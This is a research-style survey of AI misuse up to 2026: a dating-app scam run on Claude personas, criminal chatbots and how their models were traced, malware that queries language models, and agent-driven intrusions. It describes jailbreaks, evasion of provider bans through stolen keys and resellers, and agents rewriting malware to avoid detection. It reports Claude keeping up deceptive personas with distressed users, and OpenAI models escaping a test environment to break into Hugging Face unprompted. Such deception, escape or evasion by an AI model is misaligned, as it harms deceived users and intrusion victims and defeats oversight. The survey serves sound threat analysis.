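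Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio, labeled GTG-15001, that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. The studio used Anthropic's model Claude to build the apps and run many of their profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people.

Users in the United States swiped through profiles, about three-quarters of which were Claude personas and the rest real people. Matching and messaging used up an allowance that users could refill by buying in-app coins. The studio instructed Claude never to reveal that it was automated, to deflect requests for photographs or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software generated fake likes and profile visits, and tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

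The studio paid gig workers to do what Claude could not, such as appearing on live video calls or following a user on social media. A small model from another company suggested three short replies to each message, and the worker tapped one. That model also rated the attractiveness of faces and screened photographs and voice recordings. A separate image-editing model produced profile pictures.

Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks. Matching that volume would take roughly 350 people, each sending one message a minute for eight hours every day. Anthropic does not say how much money users lost. Many users probably never complained to the FBI, and those who still believed they had been talking to real people would have had no reason to mention AI.

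This scam used a leading company's hosted models, but it may not have needed a frontier one. The misuse cases in Anthropic's report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one, a case of illicit distillation, involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. Anthropic does not say which Claude model ran the dating personas. Many open-weight models can easily produce flirtatious small talk, so Claude probably made the operation more convincing or easier to run but was not essential to it. Anthropic says that the studio used no new misuse techniques and that the cases it publishes are notable rather than typical.

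The hosted service's safeguards worked poorly while the operation was running. The studio bought access through resellers in China and switched between accounts, which helped it evade Anthropic's bans and location rules for customers. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single conversation showed that the user was paying to talk to someone they believed was human. In the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude stayed in character almost every time. In a few, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, and Claude recognised the harm in its written reasoning but still replied as the persona.

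Anthropic eventually banned the accounts and shared its findings with the other AI companies whose models the studio had used. The company could reconstruct the scheme because so much of the activity had passed through its servers.

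## Criminal chatbots and malware that calls a language model

Since 2023, people on criminal forums have sold chatbots that they say won't refuse to write malicious code or phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. Most of the products that investigators managed to examine ran on well-known models, often ones that a large company hosts. More recently, hackers have written malware that, while running, sends requests to a language model.

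### WormGPT and its early rivals

WormGPT, the most famous of these products, went on sale on Hack Forums in June 2023, typically for €60 to €100 a month. According to Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, it ran on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI had released in 2021. OpenAI had released GPT-4 by then, so WormGPT's model was far behind the frontier.

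WormGPT was attributed to GPT-J in July 2023, when Kelley's *WormGPT* (2023), written for the email security company SlashNext, publicised the product. SlashNext's chief executive warned that no amount of staff training was likely to help people spot WormGPT's emails because the grammar was impeccable, according to Security Boulevard's *SlashNext Report Shows How Cybercriminals Use Generative AI* (2023). WormGPT closed on 8 August, the day the journalist Brian Krebs identified its creator.

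Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to examine WormGPT for *Malla*, but they paid for it and never received access. Other buyers reported the same. The attribution to GPT-J has some support from the sellers' side. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) reproduces a forum post by people who claimed to have developed a much-publicised criminal chatbot. They wrote that it ran on GPT-J and that a jailbroken ChatGPT, meaning one tricked into ignoring its safeguards, would work as well or better. The study doesn't name the product, but the description fits WormGPT.

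Lin and colleagues had more success with its rivals. They searched nine underground markets and forums, found 14 such services on sale between April and October 2023, and obtained samples of nine. They identified the underlying model in seven of the nine by reading source code, inspecting network traffic, and training a classifier to recognise each model's style of answer. Six used OpenAI's models and one used an open model. This small sample does not fit the news site CyberScoop's description of such products as usually assembled from open-source models and other tools.

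Three of the products used Davinci-002 or Davinci-003, older OpenAI models that Lin and colleagues class as "uncensored" because they would answer malicious requests without a jailbreak. All three products stopped working when OpenAI retired both models in January 2024, whereas EleutherAI could not have disabled copies of GPT-J that people had already downloaded.

The researchers also found 198 free malicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where users build chatbots on top of existing models. All but two ran on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. That partly reflects which models the websites offered, so it is weak evidence of what criminals would choose elsewhere.

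### One brand name, several models

After WormGPT closed, other sellers reused its name. Simonovich examined two versions advertised on BreachForums, another criminal forum, in October 2024 and February 2025. Both worked through the messaging app Telegram and, when asked, wrote a phishing email and a script to collect Windows passwords. Simonovich traced the first to Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral and the second to xAI's Grok.

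The evidence for both comes largely from the chatbots' own output. When jailbroken, the later version responded that it was powered by Grok. The earlier one revealed hidden instructions not to answer as "the standard Mixtral model" and gave technical details that match Mixtral's design. Simonovich is highly confident about Mixtral. But a chatbot's description of itself can be wrong, and a seller can write misleading instructions, so this evidence is weaker than source code or network traffic. It also doesn't show where Mixtral was running. The seller could have used a private copy or rented access from a hosting company.

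Xanthorox is the clearest case of a mislabeled product. Its seller advertised it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" for producing malware and phishing material. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it used several commercial AI products, including Google's Gemini, rather than a custom model. Open-source software connected these products to hacking tools. Customers had therefore probably been sending some of their requests to Google, despite the advertised privacy. Google then disabled the accounts and projects it had linked to Xanthorox.

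| Product | Model underneath | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, 2023 | GPT-J, open-weight | Security company's report |
| EscapeGPT, 2023 | GPT-3.5, hosted by OpenAI | Network traffic and a classifier |
| FreedomGPT, 2023 | A version of Llama 2, open-weight | Its published download link and a classifier |
| "WormGPT", October 2024 | Mixtral, open-weight | Leaked instructions and the chatbot's answers |
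| "WormGPT", February 2025 | Grok, hosted by xAI | The chatbot's answers |
| Xanthorox, reported in 2026 | Gemini and other commercial products | Google's investigation |

Two products with the same name can therefore have different origins, and a supposedly independent one may depend on a company that can shut it off. Google's analysts conclude that criminals struggle to build their own models and rely on mature commercial ones. However, the analysts could easily miss a seller who runs an open model on a private server.

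### Open models on exposed servers

Criminals can also use open models that other people have left accessible. Many people run open models with Ollama, a free program that by default accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet. A stranger may then be able to use the model for free while the owner pays for the electricity.

SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* describes a search for these servers by the security company and Censys, which scans the internet for connected devices. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 servers in 130 countries. They saw 36% of the servers only once, while about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. The most common models came from the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families, usually in sizes that fit on ordinary hardware. Almost half the servers reported that their models could use tools, such as running code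 or contacting other software.

In the most widely reported result, the researchers could read the system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave, for roughly a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5% of those models could enable harm, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026). That is just under 2% of all the models they observed. SentinelOne's own publication gives a narrower count of 201 servers, or about one in 870, with standard "uncensored" instructions that remove safeguards. It describes this as a minimum because the researchers could count only the prompts they could see.

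A scan like this can show that a server is reachable, which models it holds and sometimes what instructions they have, but not what anyone asked the models to do or whether an answer helped to harm someone. The owner of an "uncensored" model may be writing fiction or testing security, and a criminal could misuse a server whose instructions look harmless. A reachable server also may not be usable. In an earlier scan, Censys' *Ollama Drama* found about 10,600 exposed servers and sent each two test questions, but only about 1,500 answered at least one.

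The scan also misses privately run models that aren't exposed, which is how a careful criminal would run one, so its figures give neither a maximum nor a minimum for criminal use of open models. They are better evidence of the opportunity for such use than of its extent, particularly for spam and phishing, where free computing power matters more than having the best model.

The published data do not document any crimes, but some coverage treated that opportunity as crime. A SentinelOne executive told Reuters that some of the use was "obviously criminal". The AI-generated summary in *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), an entry in the OECD's automated incident monitor, went further and said that hackers are exploiting thousands of open models for scams and child sexual abuse material.

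### Malware that calls a model while it runs

Ordinary malware carries out instructions its programmer wrote in advance. A few recent programs instead get some of their instructions from a language model while running. These programs are easier to trace than criminal chatbots, because analysts who obtain one can see which service it contacts and often which model it requests.

| Malware | What it asks the model to do | Model | Status when Google reported it |
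|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrite the malware's code to avoid antivirus software | Gemini Flash | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Write commands that collect documents and system information | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, open-weight | In use against Ukraine |
| HONESTCUE | Write code that downloads and runs another program | Gemini | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | Decide where to tap on an Android phone's screen | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | No apps containing it found on Google Play |

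PROMPTSTEAL is the most serious of the four because state-backed hackers used it on real targets. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group attributed it to APT28, a group that works for the Russian government, and called it the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation. The program was disguised as an image generator, but it gathered files in the background and sent them to the hackers.

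PROMPTSTEAL used Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, but did not run its own copy. It sent requests through Hugging Face, probably with stolen access tokens. One practical reason is that a model with 32 billion parameters takes up nearly 20 gigabytes even when compressed, which is far too much to slip unnoticed onto a victim's computer. Hugging Face could cancel the tokens, so the malware lost one of the main advantages that open weights offer a criminal.

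PROMPTSTEAL probably did not need AI. It requested routine commands that a competent programmer could have written into the malware. Getting them from a model lets the commands vary, which may make the program harder for security software to recognise. But the malware then needs a working connection and an account that nobody has shut down.

The programs that called Gemini appear to have done less. PROMPTFLUX could not compromise a device or a network, and its programmer had switched off the function that would have let it update itself. HONESTCUE seems to be the work of one person or a small group with limited skill, and Google has not linked it to any known hackers. This sort of misuse is hard for a model to detect because software developers often have legitimate reasons to ask for a short program that downloads and runs a file, and HONESTCUE's requests did not indicate that the file was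 malicious.

PROMPTSPY makes better use of a model. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that the malware sends Gemini a description of the buttons and text on a phone's screen, and Gemini returns the place to tap. PROMPTSPY used this to pin itself in the phone's list of recent apps so it would keep running. Screen layouts differ between phones, so asking a model where to tap is probably more reliable than using a fixed list of positions. Even so, the task was simple enough for Flash-Lite, one of Google's smallest and cheapest models.

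Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY. Three of the four programs used Gemini, but Google sees misuse of its own model most easily, so this doesn't show that hackers prefer it. QUIETVAULT, a program that Google has also seen in real attacks, does not specify a model. It looks for AI tools that the victim has already installed and uses them to search the computer for passwords and other secrets, so the model depends on the victim.

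### Attention and harm

WormGPT's known income was small. Lin and colleagues found 84 payments, worth $28,325, to two cryptocurrency addresses that it used between July and September 2023. At least some of the customers who paid got nothing in return. The total doesn't measure how much money customers then stole with the product.

The same researchers tested the nine products they had obtained. They asked for code to exploit two known flaws in a call-centre program and received 50 attempts. Only 22 compiled, and none worked. Many of those 22 only printed a description of the flaw or opened a web page about it. The products did somewhat better against practice software with deliberate weaknesses, where seven of 39 attempts succeeded.

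Their phishing emails were also less convincing than older ones written without AI. In a survey with 83 valid responses, participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails and 69% of the others. The survey left out sender addresses and links, which people often use to spot a fake. These results apply only to products from 2023, and a service that runs on a 2026 model would almost certainly write better code and emails.

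In a later study, Hughes and colleagues collected 97,895 AI-related threads from forums used by criminals, dating from November 2022 to December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. Criminal chatbots attracted a lot of interest, but most of the discussion was requests for free access and speculation about the future. The researchers found no significant evidence of beginners successfully using these products to learn hacking or build working tools. Experienced members often said the products were not very useful, and the criminal market still relied mainly on ready-made scripts.

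*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread, found a similar gap between talk and use. Most discussion of AI was about tools and skills. The stages of carrying out a fraud and collecting the money contained only eight mentions of AI among more than 1,000 recorded events.

Google's analysts gave a more worrying account in November 2025, reporting that the underground market for AI tools had matured and was making crime easier for less skilled people. The accounts differ partly because Google drew on advertisements, which list what a product supposedly does, while Hughes and colleagues looked for buyers who said it had worked. Forum posts also miss closed groups and government hackers, and someone with a profitable method has good reason not to share it.

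These products have nevertheless caused little documented harm relative to the attention they received. Security companies have a commercial reason to publicise them. Kelley ended the post on WormGPT by offering readers a demonstration of SlashNext's email security product, and Simonovich recommends several of Cato's products. Incident databases can then make such research look like evidence of harm. The OECD's *Mainstream AI Models Hijacked for Cybercrime via WormGPT Variants* (2025) classifies the Grok and Mixtral products as having caused "realized harm", although Simonovich identifies no victims.

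Forum interest in specialised criminal chatbots has fallen since early 2024, mostly because members turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. Jailbreaking became harder after late 2024, and members complained that most jailbreaks stopped working within a week or even a few days. Some switched to open models, on which an old jailbreak keeps working because nobody can update a downloaded copy. But those models were slower, needed expensive hardware and generally gave worse results. Hughes and colleagues take this as good evidence that safeguards on hosted models deter unskilled users, even though determined ones can get past them.

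Many criminal tasks do not require a jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues extended their study to July 2026 and found that forum members had begun using Claude in large numbers, mostly for ordinary programming that supported an illegal business. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it without programming skills.

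## Computer intrusions carried out with frontier coding agents

Computer intrusions are the strongest evidence that misuse of frontier services has already caused harm. Since 2025, hackers have used Anthropic's Claude to break into companies and government bodies and steal their data, and Anthropic's records link the model to the attacks.

The intruders mostly used coding agents. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the results and choose its next step, so it can work for hours without a person approving each action. Programmers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write and test software. Hackers can use the same products to look for and exploit weaknesses in other people's systems.

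### From advice to action

Hackers at first used chatbots much as other people do, to answer questions and write code. In February 2025 OpenAI's *Cyber threat actors* (2025) described accounts, possibly linked to North Korea, that had researched phishing, malware and cryptocurrency targets. That October OpenAI (2025) reported banning accounts that Russian-speaking criminals had used to develop password-stealing programs. In both cases, a person still had to use the model's answer to carry out the attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), from the same month, concluded that attackers were using its models to speed up familiar methods and had not gained new offensive abilities from them.

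In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it said that Claude had automated 80–90% of a Chinese espionage campaign, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). Security experts had expected fully autonomous attacks to be another 12 to 18 months away.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic study, adds that the Chinese campaign compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The hackers had connected Claude Code to existing security-testing tools. Claude ran these tools itself and decided as it went along which systems to explore and what data to collect. The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's estimate of how much of the work Claude did. Without Claude, the hackers could have used more people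 or chosen fewer targets, so the figure doesn't measure how much less they would have achieved.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported on operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, Claude carried out parts of the attack or coordinated other agents that did. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Criminal groups and lone individuals were now using methods that Anthropic had seen in a suspected state campaign less than a year earlier.

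### A Russian-linked espionage group

One of the most serious cases involves a group that Anthropic labels GTG-20006. At least one member speaks Russian, and Anthropic's evidence fits public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state espionage group. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They included ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms manufacturers.

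The group stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone components, and spent several days analysing a complete software kit it had stolen for a drone's vision system. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also compromised at least three companies that run guest WiFi for hotels, which let it target the devices of guests with ties to Ukraine.

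Claude was involved at every stage, from drawing up lists of targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, and it ran some commands on victims' systems. When security software detected one of the group's malicious programs, agents altered the program until it was no longer detected. The hackers intervened mainly to refine the agents' standing instructions, although a person still made each targeting decision. Anthropic does not say what percentage of the work Claude did.

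The automatic rewriting matters because attackers normally lose time building a new program once defenders recognise the old one. Anthropic thinks capable attackers may now be able, "at least in theory", to replace their programs faster than defenders can learn to detect them.

A state espionage service already has skilled hackers, so some of these thefts would probably have happened without Claude. Claude more likely helped a small team attack more targets in less time. Microsoft separately described the hotel WiFi operation in July 2026, which gives that part of the account some outside support, but most of what the public knows about Claude's role comes from Anthropic.

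### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data from large organisations and threatens to publish it unless they pay. Anthropic found several groups of suspected affiliates using Claude, each with its own tools. Their victims lost far more data than those of the espionage group:

| Victim | What the attackers did |
|---|---|
| Technology provider | Took more than a terabyte, including millions of payment card records, and put stolen data on a public website to press for a ransom |
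| Airline | Reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records |
| Software provider | Took data belonging to about 200 of its business customers |
| Another software provider | Took data belonging to thousands of its business customers |
| Energy company | Claimed to be able to control electric-car chargers in customers' homes |

The last entry is the criminals' own claim, and Anthropic does not say how many of the airline's records they copied or how much any victim paid.

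The affiliates typically gave Claude a broad goal, such as stealing data from a particular company, and let it work out how. They often did not understand the systems they had entered. In one operation, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Another attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud account in roughly three hours.

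Claude probably made more difference to these criminals than to the espionage group, because it supplied knowledge that they lacked. But ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, and most of the new intrusions began with stolen passwords or similar credentials, which criminals have long traded. Anthropic says that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. It believes that AI has made the labour of hacking cheaper, so more organisations are now worth attacking.

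The best evidence of intrusions carried out with frontier coding agents concerns a single French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks, and the companies that supply their software, in spring 2026. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. One theft yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist then used Claude to build a dark-web search engine, with tens of millions of rows of data, that let anyone look up people affiliated with a political movement by name. Before coding agents, a lone hacker could have done some of this, but probably not all of it in one season.

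More autonomy did not always mean more damage. Anthropic notes that in several of its most serious cases, a person directed every step.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic publishes its most notable cases, which reveal little about how hackers ordinarily use Claude. Guru and colleagues studied a broader set of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers selected those with enough detail to classify, so the 832 are neither all the banned accounts nor a random sample of them.

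They summarised what each account had done and matched it to ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the non-profit MITRE. This gave 13,873 observations, with a median of 16 different techniques per account.

| Activity | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection | 84% |
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 56% |
| Moving between computers inside a breached network | 6.5% |

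Most accounts therefore used Claude to prepare an attack, and few used it to move through a victim's network as the groups in Anthropic's September report did. The pattern changed only slightly over the year, with somewhat more work on systems the attacker had apparently already entered and less phishing and tool-building. Four in five accounts had misused Claude Code. The way the accounts were selected may have inflated that share, since an agent that works for hours leaves a fuller record than a short chat.

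The most quoted result is that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding three components: the attacker's apparent threat, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. Because the components are added rather than multiplied, an account can score well above zero without any known victim. The rise therefore means that the activity looked more worrying, not that more attacks succeeded. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

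The attackers' apparent technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28. That fits Anthropic's claim that less skilled people can now do more dangerous work. This support is limited because Anthropic devised the score and judged skill from activity on its own service. The study also leaves out anyone Anthropic failed to catch and everyone who used another company's model.

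### Google's two findings

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first case it knew of in which criminals had a zero-day exploit that AI had probably helped develop. A zero-day is a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. This exploit let someone who already had a valid password bypass the second login check in a popular administration program. Several criminals planned to use it against many targets at once. Google warned the maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

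Google has high confidence that the criminals used an AI model, but it does not know which one and doubts that it was Gemini. Part of the evidence is the exploit's code, which had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and an invented severity rating. These features are better evidence that a model wrote the exploit than that it found the flaw. Google also says frontier models are good at spotting this kind of flaw, where code runs correctly but its logic contradicts what the developer intended. Because the model is unknown, the case can't be counted for either frontier services or open models, and it may have caused no harm.

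Google later found an attack that had already begun. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes the system behind it, which Google's analysts named "exploit_agent". It watched for security updates to widely used software, worked out which flaw each update had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it against sites that had not yet updated. Google believes no person took part at any stage of the intrusion. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

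The system combined frontier models with models that the attackers ran on their own hardware, but Otto does not report which tasks each handled. Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. That count covers all attackers and does not separate out those who used AI to find the flaws. The number of published exploits can also be misleading. After developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work and were probably AI-generated.

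### Why the most capable models are missing

The only misuse Anthropic found of its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos class, was one distillation case. The most advanced models may be the least misused, but there are several possible explanations for this finding.

Anthropic's own explanation is its safeguards, which it says greatly reduce Mythos's ability to perform harmful hacking tasks. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic's most capable models have filters that block requests for things like ransomware as they arrive. Security professionals must apply to a verification programme to get help with work that could serve either attack or defence. If these measures work, some hackers may have tried Fable, been refused and gone back to a less restricted model.

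However, few hackers had the chance to try. In early June 2026, Guru and colleagues described Anthropic's most capable model as not yet available to the wider public. By then, six of the nine months covered by Anthropic's September report had passed. Investigations also take time, so the report might not include misuse that began in July or August.

Attackers may not have needed a better model, because they mostly used familiar methods for which Opus or even Sonnet was evidently good enough. A more capable model would also have cost more and attracted closer monitoring.

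Anthropic may have missed some cases. Careful attackers who break a task into innocent-looking requests may escape notice on any model, and those most interested in Fable could also be the best at hiding. The distillation case shows that some people have managed to misuse a model of this class.

The published evidence can't separate these explanations, because the stronger safeguards arrived together with the newer models. A count of blocked hacking requests on Fable would help, as would a report covering a full year of public access. The missing cases are not evidence that hackers avoided frontier models, because for most of the period Opus was the most capable Claude model the public could use. But Anthropic does not state which tier each group used, so the groups may have done some of the work with its smaller models.

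### Stolen keys and resellers

Some attackers reached hosted models through other people's accounts, as the Storm-2139 group did at Microsoft. Software usually connects to a hosted model with an API key, a long password that identifies the customer to charge. Developers sometimes leave these keys exposed in public code, apps or websites.

According to Anthropic, an attacker can sell a stolen key, use it to run attacks at someone else's expense, or hide behind the customer's identity. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took keys from organisations they had broken into and used one for about three weeks to attack others, including a French retail chain. All of these keys came from customers, and Anthropic says the attackers did not break into its own systems.

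One Russian-speaking criminal mainly targeted AI companies. After stealing several providers' keys from one AI business, the criminal attacked about 30 others in four days to try to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal tried more than a dozen approaches but did not gain access.

Other attackers buy access from resellers, some of which sell cheap access to leading models by rotating through stolen keys until each one runs out. Google Threat Intelligence Group found hackers linked to China using or trying to use software that registers accounts automatically, or that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind one connection. When a company bans one account, the user can continue on the next.

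Resellers can also obscure which model a criminal used. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold discounted access to "Claude" but secretly sent customers' requests to another model, and stole the customers' Anthropic login details to resell. A buyer who later claimed to have hacked with Claude could therefore have been mistaken.

Stolen keys weaken bans, identity checks and country restrictions. Filters and trained refusals still apply, and the company still has its records. The company can cancel a key once it notices the theft, but an attacker with many stolen keys can carry on.

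### Other companies' models and open weights

OpenAI has published less about hackers using its agents. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) cover scams, influence operations and the targeting of individuals, but no network intrusions. Outside investigators have found intrusions involving OpenAI's agents. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* describes a compromised computer on which the research company OpenAnalysis found both Claude and Codex. The attacker had used them to steal data, often presenting requests as part of a legitimate security test.

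Palo Alto Networks' *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attacker whose agents broke through a company's defences, doing work that would normally take human specialists about two weeks. During negotiations, the attacker said the agents used frontier models. This claim is weaker evidence than a log, because someone demanding a ransom has reason to sound formidable.

The best-documented intrusion involving OpenAI's models happened during a test in July 2026. The models, mainly one that OpenAI had not released, escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had asked them to, so this was an accident and not misuse, but it showed that the strongest models could carry out intrusions before the public had access to them.

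There is less evidence about open-weight models. Many attackers use PentAGI, a free program that organises agents for security testing. PentAGI is not itself a model, and some hackers in Anthropic's report used it alongside Claude, so its use does not by itself show a move to open models.

The most detailed comparison comes from Palo Alto Networks, which found the working files of a hacker in Zhuhai, China. The hacker had let an agent running on DeepSeek's model choose and attack targets on its own. In a recorded session from May 2026, the agent found vulnerable software, but every attempt to break in failed because the targets' settings happened to block it. Working manually, the same hacker took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The agent also exposed the operation by accidentally making the hacker's files public.

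These results don't show that open models can't do this work, because the manual attacks exploited different flaws and so don't provide a fair comparison. The hacker also appears to have used Codex while preparing exploits, so a frontier service may have contributed to the attacks that succeeded. The agent used DeepSeek's own hosted service rather than a privately run copy of the model, and the researchers think the hacker chose that service because it had few restrictions. OpenAI's systems refused some requests and disabled an account that the company believes belonged to the hacker.

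Google's "exploit_agent" therefore remains the clearest case of attackers using models on their own hardware in a real intrusion, but it also used frontier models. Open models alone may soon be enough for such intrusions. In June 2026 the security company Graphistry called Z.ai's GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for "frontier-like" security work, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around its safeguards.

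## The cases compared by date, training compute and safeguards

The documented kinds of misuse differ in how long the ability had existed, what type of model people used and what safeguards they faced. In the table below, "at scale" means that there are many documented victims, users or outputs. "Frontier" is relative to models of the same type at the time of the misuse.

| Misuse | Capability first appeared | First documented misuse at scale | Main kind of system | At the frontier? | Safeguards | Confidence in the attribution |
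|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfake images | 2017 (face swaps), 2022 (from text) | 2023 | Open-weight: Stable Diffusion, Flux | Near it in 2022, mostly not since | Easy to switch off | High for identified tools, medium overall |
| Sexual deepfake video | 2017 (face swaps), 2024 (realistic generators) | 2025 | Open-weight: mainly Wan 2.x | Behind the best hosted models | A data filter with little visible effect | Medium |
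| Sexualised images on X | 2019 (DeepNude) | December 2025 | Hosted: Grok | Unclear for its image model | Very weak | Very high |
| AI CSAM | 2022 | 2023 | Open-weight, often with LoRAs | Several months behind | Absent or removed | Medium to high |
| Voice-cloning fraud | 2019, if reports are right | 2024–25 | Hosted: small specialist companies | Not in compute | Often only a tick box | Low |
| Criminal chatbots | 2020 (GPT-3) | 2023 | Mostly wrappers around hosted models | Mostly not | Jailbroken or absent | High for the few products examined |
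| Automated romance chat | 2022 (ChatGPT) | April 2026 | Hosted: Claude | Unknown, as the model tier is unpublished | Missed the deception | High |
| Computer intrusion by agents | 2025 | August 2025 | Hosted: Claude, sometimes Codex | Yes, or close to it | Substantial but evaded | High for published cases, low for the overall share |
| Propaganda websites (CopyCop) | 2020 (GPT-3) | March 2024 | Hosted OpenAI models, then open-weight Llama 3 | Not after the switch | Lost in the switch | Medium to high |

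Hosted services are the main system in five of the nine rows, but this count doesn't show whether they account for most misuse, because the rows differ widely in scale. One row covers nudify sites with tens of millions of monthly visitors, and another covers a single app studio. The table also omits malware that queries a model while running, because nobody has documented it at scale.

The dates are more informative. Grok's users did something that hobbyist software could do six years earlier, and voice cloning was probably about five years old when reports of its misuse became common. Intruders, by contrast, were using coding agents against many organisations within months of the first capable agents appearing, before the ability became cheap or anyone released it openly.

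### What the models took to train

Developers of large models rarely publish how much compute they used in training, but outsiders can estimate it in two ways. One is to multiply the total hours the chips ran by each chip's top speed and by the fraction of that speed achieved in training. The other is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to learn from the error.

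The first method suits Stable Diffusion 1. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, written by the university research group that helped develop the model, reports 150,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. With the 256 chips it lists, that is about 24 days. An A100 performs at most 312 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and 30% of that is a reasonable guess for what the run achieved:

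150,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 312 × 10^12 × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about 200 times below 10^25 and 2,000 times below 10^26, the two most important legal thresholds. The 30% utilization rate is an assumption, but even full use of the chips would give only 1.7 × 10^23, about 60 times below the lower threshold. The total excludes the component that interprets the user's text, which the developers took from an earlier model. Including it would probably not change the order of magnitude.

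The second method suits GPT-J, the model reported to be behind WormGPT. EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B* gives 6.05 billion parameters and 402 billion tokens:

6 × 6.05 × 10^9 × 402 × 10^9 ≈ 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP

EleutherAI lists the same total. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, therefore took about 1,400 times as much compute to train as WormGPT's model.

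A rough ceiling on the training compute of Tortoise, a voice model, is 5 × 10^21 operations. That is about what its eight graphics cards would perform in a year at 30% of their top speed of about 70 trillion operations a second each. Commercial voice models may have used more, but Epoch AI found no audio model above 10^25.

The training compute of Wan 2.x is harder to estimate. The larger Wan 2.1 model has 14 billion parameters, so by the six-times rule it would need about 120 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations. The rule undercounts for video, because relating every part of a clip to every other part takes extra operations. Epoch AI reports that Meta's video generator, Movie Gen, took slightly less than 10^25. It suspects that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and 3 took more, and believes that other leading video models did not, though it cannot rule out a few. These facts support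 only a rough range for Wan of 10^23 to 10^25.

| Model | Estimated training FLOP | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Tortoise (voice) | 5 × 10^21 or less | At least 1,900 times below |
| GPT-J | 1.5 × 10^22 | Almost 700 times below |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 5 × 10^22 | 200 times below |
| Smallest Llama 3 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 14 times below |
| Wan 2.x | 10^23 to 10^25 | Probably below |
| Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3 times above |
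| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 (speculative) | 5 times above |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 15 times above |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46 times above |

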